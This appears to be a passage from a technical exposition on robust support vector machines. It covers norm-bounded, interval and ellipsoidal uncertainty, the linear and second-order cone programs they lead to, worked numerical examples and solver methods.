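The norm that bounds the perturbation also determines how the classifier distributes its weights. Take one positive example at (2, 1) and one negative example at (−2, −1), with ρ = 1. Require zero robust loss for both and, among the classifiers that achieve it, choose the one whose w has the smallest dual norm. By symmetry b = 0, and both examples give the same constraint:

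2w₁ + w₂ − ‖w‖_dual ≥ 1

For L1-bounded perturbations, the dual norm is t = max(|w₁|, |w₂|). The first two terms sum to at most 3t, with equality only when both weights equal t. The constraint becomes 3t − t ≥ 1, so t = 0.5 and w = (0.5, 0.5).

For L∞-bounded perturbations, the dual norm of w is s = |w₁| + |w₂|. The first two terms now add up to at most 2s, and equal 2s only when w₂ = 0, so s = 1 and w = (1, 0).

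For L2-bounded perturbations, the best w points from one example to the other. Its length r satisfies √5·r − r = 1, so r ≈ 0.81 and w ≈ (0.72, 0.36).

The table also gives the distance from (2, 1) to each boundary, measured in all three norms:

| Bound on the perturbation | Norm of w | w | Boundary | L1 distance | L2 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L∞ | (0.5, 0.5) | x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 3 | 2.12 | 1.5 |
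| L2 | L2 | (0.72, 0.36) | 2x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| L∞ | L1 | (1, 0) | x₁ = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each classifier has the largest distance in the norm for which it was optimal. Pedroso and Murata (1999), in *Optimisation on support vector machines*, show the same pattern for the points (0, 1) and (2, 0). The boundary runs at 45 degrees for L1 distance and parallel to an axis for L∞ distance.

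L1-bounded perturbations lead to an L∞ penalty and even weights. Because the adversary attacks the largest weight, the best defence is to have no weight that stands out. The sparsity-inducing L1 penalty, which people easily assume goes with L1-bounded perturbations, comes from L∞-bounded ones, where each additional nonzero weight gives the adversary more to exploit.

Inconsistent names in the literature add to the confusion. Pedroso and Murata name their "L1 norm" machine after the distance, and it minimises the largest absolute weight. Dedieu and Mazumder name their "L1-SVM" after the penalty it minimises, which is the sum of the absolute weights. Wang and Pardalos use "L1 regularization" for the ordinary soft-margin SVM, whose penalty is linear in the losses ξ_i.

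"Even" has a precise meaning here. In an optimal solution of the LP, any feature with v_j ≠ 0 has a weight of exactly t or −t, with the sign of v_j, where v is again Σ_i α_i y_i x_i. Only features with v_j = 0 can have a weight in between. The LP always has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible set. At such a corner, if t > 0 and k examples have a margin of exactly 1 + ρ_i t, at most k − 2 weights lie strictly between −t and t. With 1,000 messages and 10,000 words, at least 9,002 words therefore have weights of the same size, even if the evidence about some of them is weak.

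A word that occurs in no training message has v_j = 0 for any α_i, and its weight can take any value between −t and t without changing the training loss. Removing such words before training is safest, since the program does not determine which of these values the weight takes.

The two-point example exaggerates how much the choice of norm matters. Pedroso and Murata observe that, for separable data, more training examples leave fewer hyperplanes that separate the classes, and the solutions for the three norms move closer together. The choice matters most when there are many features and few examples.

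### What the budget and the penalty each do

In the two-point example, the budget changes the length of w but not the boundary. The solution in the L1 case is (0.5, 0.5) with an adversary and (1/3, 1/3) without one. The same holds for any separable data with hard constraints and equal budgets. If (w, b) satisfies the robust constraints, dividing both by 1 + ρ‖w‖_dual gives a classifier that satisfies the ordinary constraints, and the smallest robust w corresponds to the smallest ordinary w. The robust classifier therefore has the same boundary as the ordinary classifier that maximises the smallest distance to an example, measured in the norm of the perturbation. The University of Waterloo lecture notes *Support Vector Machines (SVM)* define the SVM this way for a general norm.

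El Ghaoui (2002), in *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, presents the SVM as the search for the largest noise radius at which the two classes remain separable. Training then determines the radius, so it does not have to be chosen beforehand. In the example, the radius is half the distance between the two points: 3 in L1, 2.24 in L2 and 2 in L∞.

Near that limit, the weights become very large. For L1-bounded perturbations of size ρ, the two-point example has t = 1/(3 − ρ), which is 0.5 at ρ = 1 but 10 at ρ = 2.9. The penalty λt prevents this. With soft constraints and λ = 1, achieving zero loss incurs a penalty of 1/(3 − ρ), while w = 0 incurs a loss of 2, so the optimal solution switches to w = 0 once ρ exceeds 2.5. Getting a nonzero classifier at large ρ therefore requires a small λ, although setting λ = 0 can be expected to produce very large weights just before the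 data stop being robustly separable.

When the budgets differ or some examples have positive losses, the robust program can give a different boundary from the ordinary program. An example with a large ρ_i needs a larger margin than one with a small ρ_i, so the boundary tends to move away from the examples whose features are least certain.

### Where the linear programs came from

LPs for classification are older than the SVM. Mangasarian dates the first, for separable data, to his own work of 1965. Smith's version for inseparable data followed in 1968, and a more general one by Bennett and Mangasarian in 1992. None of the three explicitly accounted for the margin between the classes.

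In *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (1997), Mangasarian looked for the plane that minimises the sum of its distances to the misclassified points, measured in any norm. The weight vector must have a dual norm of exactly 1, and such vectors do not form a convex set. He found that the problem can be solved in polynomial time only for L1 distance, by solving 2d linear programs. For every other p-norm, a related decision problem is NP-complete.

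The difference arises because, for L1 distance, the weight vectors of dual norm 1 form the surface of a cube, which has only 2d faces, and the problem on each face is an LP. For L∞ distance, they form the surface of a diamond, which has 2^d faces. The hinge loss avoids this difficulty by requiring a margin of 1, which fixes the scale, so t only has to bound the weights from above.

Mangasarian's 2003 report derives an LP differently. He divides the sum of the distances of the points on the wrong side by the width of the strip between the classes, measuring both in the same norm. The norm of w cancels, leaving the plain hinge loss whichever norm is used. In the robust program, the norm of w cannot cancel because ρ_i t appears inside each margin constraint. "Robust" in the report's title means that the method tolerates overlapping classes, and the report does not consider adversarial perturbations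 of the data.

Pedroso and Murata compared the LPs with the usual QP on four standard data sets, again without perturbations. The test accuracies of the three norms were within one percentage point of each other on every data set. The L1 machine took 9% to 76% of the QP's computing time. These timings come from a general-purpose nonlinear solver, so they are a poor guide to today's software, which has fast specialised methods for the ordinary SVM. Their experiment on updating a classifier is more useful. After adding one example, re-solving the L1 program from the old solution took 3% to 11% as long as solving it from scratch. If the new example already has a large enough margin, the old solution remains optimal.

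Theodore Trafalis and his co-authors at the University of Oklahoma added an adversary to these programs. Trafalis and Alwazzi (2003), in *Robust optimization in support vector machine training with bounded errors*, studied how stable the solution of an LP-based SVM is when the inputs change by a bounded amount, and reported preliminary tests on toy and real data. Alwazzi's dissertation, *Robust optimization in support-vector machines and applications*, considers perturbations in the feature space of a kernel, which lead to an SOCP. Alwazzi tests the method on the AND and XOR functions, echocardiograms, breast cancer data and regression problems including the lynx data, and reports results consistent with the aim of stability. These problems are small, and AND and XOR have only four possible inputs each, so the tests are better evidence that the method works than that it is needed.

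Trafalis and Gilbert then set out the theory for separable and inseparable data in *Robust classification and regression using support vector machines* (2006), where the robust problem is an LP or an SOCP. They published a paper on computational issues in 2007. Wang and Pardalos credit Trafalis and his colleagues with the general norm-bounded model, which includes the L1 program as a special case.

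Wang and Pardalos contrast the robust program with a model by Bi and Zhang that looks similar but has the opposite effect. Bi and Zhang also let each example move within a ball, but the optimisation chooses the movement together with w and b. An example can then satisfy its margin constraint by moving away from the boundary, even though most of its ball lies too close. The formulas differ in the sign of the perturbation term ρ_i t, which the robust program subtracts from the margin and Bi and Zhang's model adds.

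### Solving large problems

Ordinary LP software is enough for small and medium-sized problems. Dedieu and Mazumder found that commercial solvers handled the L1-penalised SVM well with about 100 examples and 10,000 features, but struggled when the number of examples or features was large, around ten thousand. They instead solve a sequence of much smaller LPs.

Constraint generation leaves out examples. For the robust program it works as follows:

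1. Solve the LP with a subset of the examples.
2. Compute the robust loss max(0, 1 − m_i + ρ_i t) of every example left out.
3. Add the examples with a positive loss and solve again, starting from the previous solution.
4. Stop when no example outside the subset has a positive loss.

The final solution from constraint generation is optimal for the full data set, because leaving out examples can only lower the minimum loss and the examples still left out add no loss at that solution. The method works well when most examples lie far from the boundary. It differs from Nguyen and colleagues' screening rules, which discard an example only when it is proven safe to do so, in that it leaves out examples without proof and adds them back later if needed.

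Column generation does the same for features. Dedieu and Mazumder start with a few promising features, solve the LP, and use the dual solution to test the rest. With an L1 penalty, an excluded feature can improve the solution only if |Σ_i α_i y_i x_ij| exceeds λ. Most features never pass this test because most weights are zero, so the method can handle up to about a million features when there are a few hundred examples. Dedieu and Mazumder report that it is orders of magnitude faster than commercial and specialised solvers.

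Column generation helps much less with L1-bounded perturbations, because the weights have similar magnitudes and few features can be left out. Dedieu and Mazumder's version for grouped features adds a whole group to the LP at once, and the L∞ penalty puts every feature in a single group. The program can therefore use constraint generation to handle many examples, but it needs another way to handle many features.

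Mangasarian's *A Newton Method for Linear Programming* targets LPs with about a million constraints and about a hundred variables. The robust program has this shape if there are a million examples, few features and hard constraints. Soft constraints add a variable ξ_i for every example, so the program would then have more than a million variables.

For problems with many samples and many features, the most active research is on first-order methods. The two classical methods for LPs are the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the feasible set, and interior-point methods, which move through its interior. Lu and Yang (2025) explain in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* that both rely on factorising large matrices, which is hard to spread over the thousands of small cores of a graphics processor (GPU). According to *Accelerating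 a Linear Programming Algorithm on AMD GPUs* (2025), first-order methods need much less computation per step than higher-order methods but take many more steps.

Most of the new solvers build on the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which Chambolle and Pock introduced in 2011. It keeps one guess for the variables of the LP and another for the multipliers of its constraints, such as the α_i. Each round first moves w, b, t and the losses a short way in the direction that lowers the objective plus the weighted constraint violations. It then raises the multipliers of violated constraints and lowers those of constraints with slack, though never below zero. The main work in a round is multiplying the constraint matrix by one vector and its transpose by another. For text data this takes little computation because each message contains only a few of the words in the vocabulary.

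Lu and Yang measured how much a GPU speeds up the individual operations on 383 problems from MIPLIB, a public library of optimisation problems. The speedup for multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector grew with the size of the problem, but the speedup for the factorisations depended on the structure of the matrix and did not grow consistently with size.

PDLP, an LP solver based on PDHG, won the 2024 Beale–Orchard-Hays Prize for computational optimisation. *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) describes two faster successors: cuPDLPx, which outperforms an earlier GPU version of PDLP, and HPR-LP, which outperforms PDLP by a significant margin. The basic guarantee for these methods is that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k rounds, so ten times the accuracy may take ten times as many rounds. Restarting the method at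 suitable moments makes it converge much faster on LPs. High accuracy matters less here than in many uses of linear programming, because a tiny error in the weights changes the class of very few messages.

The speed of PDHG depends on settings such as the step size and the relative weight of the primal and dual steps. *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming* (2026) studies how to tune these settings on sample problems with guarantees for new ones. This could suit robust SVMs, because choosing ρ and λ by cross-validation requires solving many similar LPs.

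## Interval uncertainty and sparse robust classifiers

An L∞ bound gives every feature the same tolerance, but measurements are rarely equally precise. A laboratory may know one blood marker to within 2% and another only to within 30%, and the second marker's precision may also vary between samples. Interval data record these differences by giving a lower bound l_ij and an upper bound u_ij for feature j of example i. Training on intervals again means solving an LP. L1-bounded perturbations gave almost all weights the same size, but here most weights can be zero, and features with wide intervals are among the first to get zero weight.

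Intervals can also describe things other than measurement error. *Support Vector Regression for imprecise data* (Carrizosa, Gordillo and Plastria, 2007) uses them for quantities that vary, such as the temperature over a day or a patient's blood pressure over several readings, and for summaries of databases too large to process record by record. *Interval discriminant analysis using Support Vector Machines* (Angulo, Anguita and González, 2007) adds verbal assessments and binned continuous values. A day's temperature has no single true value for the classifier to recover, but the mathematics is the same as for measurement error, since the classifier has to work on the whole interval in both cases.

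### The linear program

Take the midpoint of each interval as the nominal value x_ij, and let r_ij = (u_ij − l_ij)/2 be its half-width. The adversary moves each feature to whichever end of its interval lowers the margin, so the margin falls by Σ_j r_ij|w_j|, and the robust loss of example i is

max(0, 1 − m_i + Σ_j r_ij|w_j|)

To remove the absolute values, the trainer adds a variable s_j for each feature and solves

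minimise Σ_i ξ_i + λ Σ_j s_j over w, b, s and ξ, subject to

- y_i(w·x_i + b) − Σ_j r_ij s_j ≥ 1 − ξ_i for every example i
- −s_j ≤ w_j ≤ s_j for every feature j
- ξ_i ≥ 0 for every example i

The s_j play the part that t played in the L1 program, and some optimal solution has s_j = |w_j| for every j.

For 1,000 messages and 10,000 words, this program has 21,001 variables and 22,000 constraints. The L1 program has the same number of constraints and about half as many variables. The constraint matrices differ more. If every word has an interval of positive width in every message, each margin constraint contains all 10,000 s_j, even though the message contains only a few of the words. When all the widths are equal, one extra variable for the sum of the s_j avoids this.

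Carrizosa and colleagues and Angulo and colleagues remove the absolute values differently. They write w_j as w_j⁺ − w_j⁻, with both parts at least 0, so that the ends of the intervals appear directly in the constraints. The lowest score that a positive example can have is

Σ_j w_j⁺ l_ij − Σ_j w_j⁻ u_ij + b

The program allows both parts of w_j to be positive at once. But raising both by the same amount leaves w_j unchanged and can only lower this score, so it never improves the solution.

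Angulo and colleagues compare the size of this formulation with two alternatives. One lists all the corners of every box and treats each corner as an ordinary example. The other adapts a method by Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik for building expert rules into an SVM. It uses LP duality to guarantee that a whole polyhedron lies on the correct side of the boundary, at the cost of separate multipliers for each example. The counts below leave out b and assume hard constraints, for n examples and d features:

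| Formulation | Variables | Constraints | With n = 1,000 and d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List all corners | d | n·2^d | 20 variables, about 1.05 billion constraints |
| Separate multipliers | 2nd | (2d + 1)n | 40,000 variables, 41,000 constraints |
| Split weights | 2d | n + 2d | 40 variables, 1,040 constraints |

Separate multipliers for each example are unnecessary because, for a box, the best multipliers are the positive and negative parts of w, and these differ between examples only through the label.

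Angulo and colleagues tested their classifier on two artificial data sets. The method recovered the ordinary SVM on one, where the intervals did not matter, while the intervals changed the decision boundary on the other. These tests check that the method behaves as intended, but they provide little evidence about its accuracy on real data.

### Wide intervals and small weights

Suppose a classifier uses two blood markers, rescaled so that 0 is the average. An ill patient has recorded values (2, 2) and a healthy one (−2, −2). Marker A is accurate to within 0.5 and marker B to within 1.5.

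The ordinary SVM ignores the tolerances and chooses w = (0.25, 0.25), which gives both patients a margin of exactly 1. The adversary can lower either margin by 0.125 + 0.375 = 0.5, so each patient has a robust loss of 0.5. Zero robust loss requires

2w_A + 2w_B − 0.5|w_A| − 1.5|w_B| ≥ 1

which, for positive weights, is 1.5w_A + 0.5w_B ≥ 1. The solution with the smallest L2 norm is (0.6, 0.2), so the more accurate marker gets three times the weight. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is (0.67, 0) and drops marker B altogether.

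The dual problem shows when this happens in general. Each example again has a multiplier α_i between 0 and 1, and the α_i of the two classes have equal sums. In place of the single norm constraint of the L1 program, there is now one constraint per feature:

|Σ_i α_i y_i x_ij| ≤ λ + Σ_i α_i r_ij

The left side measures how well feature j separates the examples that are close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. The right side adds up the uncertainty of the feature in those examples. If the left side is smaller, the feature has zero weight in every optimal solution. Uncertainty in examples far from the boundary does not affect either side, because their α_i is 0. A feature can therefore keep a nonzero weight despite some very poor measurements, as long as it is accurate in the examples that are hard to classify.

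The LP also limits how many weights can be nonzero. At an optimal corner of the feasible set, if k examples have a margin of exactly 1 + Σ_j r_ij s_j, at most k − 1 features have nonzero weights. With 1,000 messages and 10,000 words, k is at most 1,000, so at least 9,001 words have a weight of zero.

Replacing the penalty λ Σ_j s_j with ½‖w‖₂², as both of the 2007 papers do, gives a quadratic program. Its weights still include exact zeros, which is unusual for an SVM with an L2 penalty. With v_j = Σ_i α_i y_i x_ij and R_j = Σ_i α_i r_ij, the optimal weight is

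w_j = sign(v_j) · max(0, |v_j| − R_j)

where α_i can now range up to C, the cost of a unit of loss. The ordinary SVM has w_j = v_j. Intervals reduce each weight by the uncertainty R_j of its feature, and a feature whose uncertainty exceeds |v_j| drops out. In the example with two markers, both α_i are 0.2, so v = (0.8, 0.8), R = (0.2, 0.6) and w = (0.6, 0.2), as before.

If every feature has the same half-width r in every example, the fall in margin is r‖w‖₁, so the L1 norm of the weights appears inside each hinge. If the widths differ between features but not between examples, dividing each feature by its half-width gives the same case with r = 1. Without a penalty, the program does not depend on the units of measurement. Recording a length in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies its interval by ten and divides its weight by ten, leaving r_ij|w_j| unchanged. This holds only if the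 widths are rescaled with the data. Standardising the features but keeping the original widths changes the uncertainty set.

### Three losses for interval data

Laurent El Ghaoui, Gert Lanckriet and Georges Natsoulis set out this approach in *Robust Classification with Interval Data* (2003). Santosa (2005), in *Learning from Data with Uncertainty*, summarises their model. They put the nominal data in a matrix X and the expected size of each error in a second matrix Σ of the same shape. The true data matrix can be any Z with

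X − ρΣ ≤ Z ≤ X + ρΣ

where the inequalities apply entry by entry. The half-widths are therefore r_ij = ρσ_ij. Separating them into two factors is convenient in practice, because repeated measurements or the instrument's specification can supply the relative sizes σ_ij, which leaves only the scale ρ to tune. At ρ = 0 the problem is ordinary training.

El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis applied the model to three loss functions. The hinge loss gives the LP above. For the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m_i)), the margin again falls by ρ Σ_j σ_ij|w_j|, and the problem is convex but no longer an LP. The logistic loss is never zero, so every interval affects the classifier, although examples far from the boundary have a tiny effect.

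Their third loss comes from the minimax probability machine, a classifier that uses only the mean and covariance matrix of each class. It chooses the hyperplane with the highest guaranteed probability of classifying a new example correctly, across all distributions with those means and covariances. Moving one example within its box changes the mean and covariance of its class, so the effect on the loss depends on where the other examples are. The argument that treats each example separately therefore does not apply directly.

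The 2003 report observes that the robust classifiers tend to be sparse and gives some theoretical reasons for this. For the hinge loss, the dual constraints above explain the sparsity.

### Liknon and molecular profiles

Sparsity is valuable in molecular profiling, where a tissue sample provides measurements of thousands of gene transcripts but a study has few samples. Biologists want to know which transcripts distinguish a tumour from normal tissue, as well as having a classifier that works. Liknon, a method that Chiranjib Bhattacharyya and his colleagues developed for this purpose, solves the LP

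minimise ‖w‖₁ + C Σ_i max(0, 1 − m_i)

This is a 1-norm SVM with no adversary. The same optimisation trains the classifier and selects the features, since the transcripts with nonzero weights form the shortlist.

The measurements are noisy, but the nominal method treats them as exact. In *Robust Sparse Hyperplane Classifiers*, Bhattacharyya, Grate and colleagues (2004) therefore gave each sample its own uncertainty set. They kept the L1 penalty but used ellipsoids instead of boxes, which makes the problem an SOCP. On existing transcript profiles related to breast cancer, the robust version of Liknon generalised better than the nominal one. They had to estimate the ellipsoids from the data with heuristics, so the comparison tests the heuristics and the robust formulation together, on one kind of data.

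The two models produce sparsity in different ways. In the interval model, the uncertainty term Σ_j r_ij|w_j| has a kink at zero for each feature, so uncertainty alone can remove a feature. An ellipsoid with independent errors gives a term proportional to the square root of Σ_j r_ij²w_j². This term is smooth at w_j = 0 as long as some other uncertain feature has a nonzero weight, so a very small w_j adds almost nothing to it. Robust Liknon therefore relies on its separate L1 penalty to set weights to zero. For a biologist choosing transcripts to study further, the interval model helps by directly penalising unreliable transcripts, but it may remove a noisy transcript that is useful in combination with others.

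### Intervals for missing values

A missing value can be treated as a very uncertain one. Carrizosa and colleagues replace it with an interval based on the recorded values of the same feature in the same class. The usual method replaces it with a single number, such as the mean of the recorded values, which the classifier then treats as being as certain as a real measurement.

Suppose one ill patient's record is missing a marker value, and the other ill patients have values of 1, 2, 2 and 3. Filling in the mean gives 2 with no uncertainty. Using the range gives [1, 3], which has the same midpoint but a half-width of 1, so a weight of 0.8 on this marker lowers the patient's worst-case margin by 0.8. To keep the same margin, the patient's recorded features have to contribute 0.8 more.

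The choice of interval matters a great deal. If one of the recorded values were 9 instead of 3, the range would become [1, 9], with midpoint 5 and half-width 4. An interval based on quartiles is less sensitive to such outliers. Carrizosa and colleagues consider several ways to construct the interval.

A feature that is often missing has a large R_j and tends to lose its weight. This is sensible if the gaps are accidental. But a doctor may order a test only for patients who already look ill, in which case the gap is informative. The interval does not preserve that information, though a separate feature recording whether the test took place would. A new patient's class is unknown, so an interval based on the values of one class cannot be chosen for them. Prediction needs another rule, such as an interval based on both classes together.

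*Classification problems with imprecise data through separating hyperplanes* (2007) reports that intervals are useful in practice for databases with missing values. It also treats the more general problem in which the objects to be classified are themselves sets. The score of a box is a range:

w·x + b − Σ_j r_j|w_j| to w·x + b + Σ_j r_j|w_j|

With the weights (0.6, 0.2) from the example above, a new patient at (0.2, 1) with the same tolerances has a score of 0.32 ± 0.6. This range, from −0.28 to 0.92, includes zero, so the hyperplane cuts through the box. The 2007 paper defines two rules based on the hyperplane, one crisp and one fuzzy. A crisp rule must assign a single class, and one based on the midpoint would classify this patient as ill. A fuzzy rule can assign partial membership, for instance the share of the range above zero, which is 77% here. Treating that share as a probability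 requires a further assumption about how likely the different scores are.

Carrizosa and colleagues extend the same idea to regression, where both the features and the quantity to predict can be intervals. Support vector regression ignores errors up to a tolerance ε and penalises larger ones in proportion to the excess. A prediction can be too high or too low, so the uncertainty term Σ_j r_ij|w_j| appears in two constraints per example.

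They offer two ways to measure the error between a predicted and an observed interval. The maximum distance is the largest gap between any point of one and any point of the other. The Hausdorff distance, for intervals, is the larger of the gap between their lower ends and the gap between their upper ends. If both intervals are [1, 3], the maximum distance is 2 and the Hausdorff distance is 0. The maximum distance penalises wide intervals even when they match perfectly, which is suitable when the observed interval contains a single unknown value. The Hausdorff distance makes more sense when the interval is a real range, such as a day's temperatures.

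### When every feature errs at once

The interval LP protects against every feature having its largest possible error in the harmful direction at once. This might happen with two features but practically never does with thousands of independent measurements, and protecting against it can make the classifier useless.

Suppose there are 1,000 features, the recorded values are all 0.5 for a positive example and all −0.5 for a negative one, and every value may be off by up to 0.6. Each feature of the positive example then lies between −0.1 and 1.1, and each feature of the negative one between −1.1 and 0.1. These ranges overlap around zero in every feature, so w = 0 minimises the total robust loss, and adding more features of the same kind does not help. But if the errors are independent and average zero, the mean of the 1,000 features is almost certainly close to 0.5 for the positive example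 and −0.5 for the negative one, and a classifier with equal weights would almost never be wrong.

Bhadra, Nath, Ben-Tal and Bhattacharyya respond to this objection in *Interval Data Classification under Partial Information* (2009) with a less demanding chance constraint, which requires each uncertain example to satisfy its margin constraint with high probability rather than everywhere in its box. They assume that the trainer knows each feature's interval and mean, but not the rest of its distribution. The mean need not be the midpoint of the interval, which is useful for skewed quantities that are usually near one end of their range.

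Computing such a probability exactly would require the full distribution. Bhadra and colleagues replace it with an upper bound based on Bernstein's inequalities, which limit how far a sum of random terms is likely to stray from its mean. The bound turns the problem into an SOCP. A simpler inequality, due to Hoeffding, shows how this works. If the errors are independent with mean zero, the probability that the margin falls by t or more is at most

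exp(−t² / (2 Σ_j r_ij² w_j²))

Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability ε and solving for t gives the fall in margin to allow for:

√(2 ln(1/ε)) · √(Σ_j r_ij² w_j²)

In the example with 1,000 features, if each feature has a weight of 0.01, the positive example has a margin of 5. The box lowers it by 6, to −1. With ε = 1%, the chance constraint lowers it by only 0.58, to 4.42.

With equal weights, equal widths and ε = 1%, the probabilistic allowance exceeds the box's allowance when there are nine features or fewer. The box's allowance is always valid, so the trainer can use whichever is smaller. A convex program can also split each weight into two parts and apply the box to one and the probabilistic bound to the other.

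Bhadra and colleagues report that their classifiers are less conservative, have larger margins, and handle interval uncertainty better than existing methods on synthetic and real data sets. The comparisons on data are the relevant evidence of better predictions, because a weaker requirement can be expected to allow larger margins whether or not predictions improve.

The intervals and means alone do not justify such a large reduction. Suppose the 1,000 errors are either all at the harmful end or all at the harmless end, with equal probability. Every feature still has the same interval and mean, but the box's worst case now happens half the time. Bernstein's and Hoeffding's inequalities in their usual forms exclude this by assuming independent terms. Independence is plausible for separate instruments, but less so for a microarray, where one badly prepared sample can distort thousands of readings.

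Correlated errors do not always justify the box either. If a scanner raises every reading by the same amount c, the score changes by c Σ_j w_j, and positive and negative weights largely cancel. The box allows for a change of c Σ_j|w_j|, which requires raising some readings and lowering others according to the signs of their weights. Only someone who knows the weights would do that, so the box suits a deliberate attacker better than a faulty scanner.

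## Ellipsoidal uncertainty and second-order cone programs

A scanner that raises every reading by the same amount moves an example along a single direction. A covariance matrix can describe this kind of error, which a box cannot, because it includes both the typical size of each feature's error and which errors occur together. The uncertainty set is then an ellipsoid, and the robust counterpart is a second-order cone program (SOCP). The same program can also be derived from a probabilistic constraint, without assuming an adversary.

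### The ellipsoid and the program

Let x_i be the nominal position of example i and S_i the covariance matrix of its error. (Most papers write Σ_i, but S_i keeps the matrix apart from the summation sign.) The adversary may add any perturbation of the form

δ = S_i^(1/2) u, with ‖u‖₂ ≤ κ_i

where S_i^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is S_i, and κ_i sets the size of the ellipsoid. The score changes by w·δ, which equals (S_i^(1/2) w)·u. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the margin falls by at most

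κ_i ‖S_i^(1/2) w‖₂ = κ_i √(w·S_i w)

If the features have covariance S_i, the score has standard deviation √(w·S_i w), so κ_i is a number of standard deviations. The worst perturbation is −y_i κ_i S_i w / √(w·S_i w).

Suppose two blood markers each have an error with standard deviation 0.5, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.8. With κ = 1, the worst perturbation in the ellipsoid reduces the margin by 0.95 for the weights (1, 1) but by only 0.32 for (1, −1), because most of the error cancels in the difference. In a box with half-width 0.5, the worst perturbation reduces the margin by 1 for both. For the weights (1, 0), the worst perturbation in the ellipsoid is (0.5, 0.4). It changes the second marker even though that marker has zero weight, because a large error in the first usually comes with a large error in the second.

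Bhattacharyya, Pannagadatta and Smola point out in *A Second Order Cone programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data* that the matrix S_i need not have full rank. The uncertainty can therefore be limited to some features or directions. For the faulty scanner, every entry of S_i is σ², so the ellipsoid flattens into a line segment and the margin falls by κσ|Σ_j w_j|.

The robust counterpart is

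minimise ½‖w‖₂² + C Σ_i ξ_i over w, b and ξ, subject to

- y_i(w·x_i + b) − κ_i‖S_i^(1/2) w‖₂ ≥ 1 − ξ_i for every example i
- ξ_i ≥ 0 for every example i

*Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data* (Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola, 2006) replaces the squared norm in the objective with the constraint ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, because an SOCP needs a linear objective. The two versions have the same solution for suitable C and W.

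The size of the program depends on how much the ellipsoids differ. If they are all spheres, a single variable t ≥ ‖w‖₂ replaces every norm, and the program has one cone constraint and n linear ones. The same substitution works when all the examples share one matrix. If every example has its own matrix, there are n cone constraints, each of which can involve every weight. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, one full covariance matrix has about 50 million distinct entries, so text classifiers need matrices that are diagonal, shared or limited to a few features.

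For uncertainty sets without a convenient formula, Shivaswamy and colleagues suggest drawing random points from each set and requiring the margin to hold at every point. An ordinary SVM solver can handle the resulting problem, but the method needs many points. With 20 decision variables, the bound they use requires about 1,050 points per example for 99% confidence that at most a tenth of the set violates the margin, and this number grows in proportion to the number of decision variables.

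### From a probability to a multiplier

Instead of choosing κ directly, a trainer can choose a probability. Let X_i be the true position of example i, a random vector with mean x_i and covariance S_i, and require

Pr( y_i(w·X_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i ) ≥ η

The signed score of X_i has mean m_i and standard deviation s_i = √(w·S_i w). If the error is Gaussian, so is the score, and it falls below m_i − Φ⁻¹(η)s_i with probability 1 − η, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The requirement is therefore the SOCP constraint with κ = Φ⁻¹(η).

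If the trainer knows only the mean and covariance, the requirement has to hold for every distribution with that mean and covariance. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, a random quantity falls κ or more standard deviations below its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + κ²). Setting this bound equal to 1 − η gives κ = √(η/(1 − η)).

| Required probability η | κ for Gaussian errors | κ from mean and covariance alone |
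|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 3 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 4.36 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 9.95 |

Bhattacharyya and his co-authors derived the Gaussian version in 2004, and the same three researchers extended it to arbitrary distributions in 2006. (The 2006 paper writes γ for the multiplier and κ for the probability, and some of its constraints print 1 − κ where the formula needs κ.)

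The larger multiplier cannot be reduced in general, because some distribution attains it. In that distribution, at η = 90%, the score is three standard deviations below its mean with probability 10% and a third of a standard deviation above it otherwise. An instrument that is usually slightly off but fails badly one time in ten behaves like this. The Gaussian multiplier is more realistic for an instrument whose errors come from many small independent causes.

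With Gaussian errors, the ellipsoid contains the true example with probability less than η. For η = 90%, this probability is 56% with two features and less than one in ten million with 20. Covering 90% of the distribution with 20 features would require κ = 5.3. The chance constraint requires a much smaller κ because most points outside the ellipsoid are still on the right side of the boundary.

The guarantee also applies to each example separately, so with η = 90% and 1,000 examples, up to 100 may on average miss their required margins. It limits how often an example misses but not by how much, which a constraint on the summed loss would address. The slack ξ_i weakens the guarantee further, since the constraint guarantees a margin of only 0.6 if ξ_i = 0.4 and no longer guarantees the correct class if ξ_i exceeds 1.

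Covariances give a looser bound than intervals when the errors are independent and η is close to 1. In the example of 1,000 features with errors of at most 0.6 and weights of 0.01, the standard deviation of the score is at most 0.19. At η = 99%, the Chebyshev multiplier allows for a fall of 1.89 in the score, compared with 0.58 under Hoeffding's inequality. But unlike Hoeffding's inequality, the Chebyshev constraint remains valid for correlated errors, as long as S_i includes the correlations.

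### One ellipsoid around each class

The minimax probability machine, one of the three classifiers that El Ghaoui and colleagues adapted to interval data, applies the same inequality to whole classes. In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) choose the hyperplane that minimises the worst-case probability of misclassifying a new example, given only each class's mean and covariance.

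Let μ₊ and S₊ be the mean and covariance of the positive class, and μ₋ and S₋ those of the negative class. Each class is on its own side with probability at least α, whatever its distribution, if

- w·μ₊ + b ≥ κ√(w·S₊w)
- −(w·μ₋ + b) ≥ κ√(w·S₋w)

with κ = √(α/(1 − α)). Adding the two lines removes b and shows that κ can be at most

w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (√(w·S₊w) + √(w·S₋w))

Kim, Magnani and Boyd, in *Robust Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, give this ratio as the criterion that the machine maximises. Rescaling w leaves the ratio unchanged, so the trainer can fix the numerator at 1 and solve

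minimise √(w·S₊w) + √(w·S₋w) subject to w·(μ₊ − μ₋) = 1

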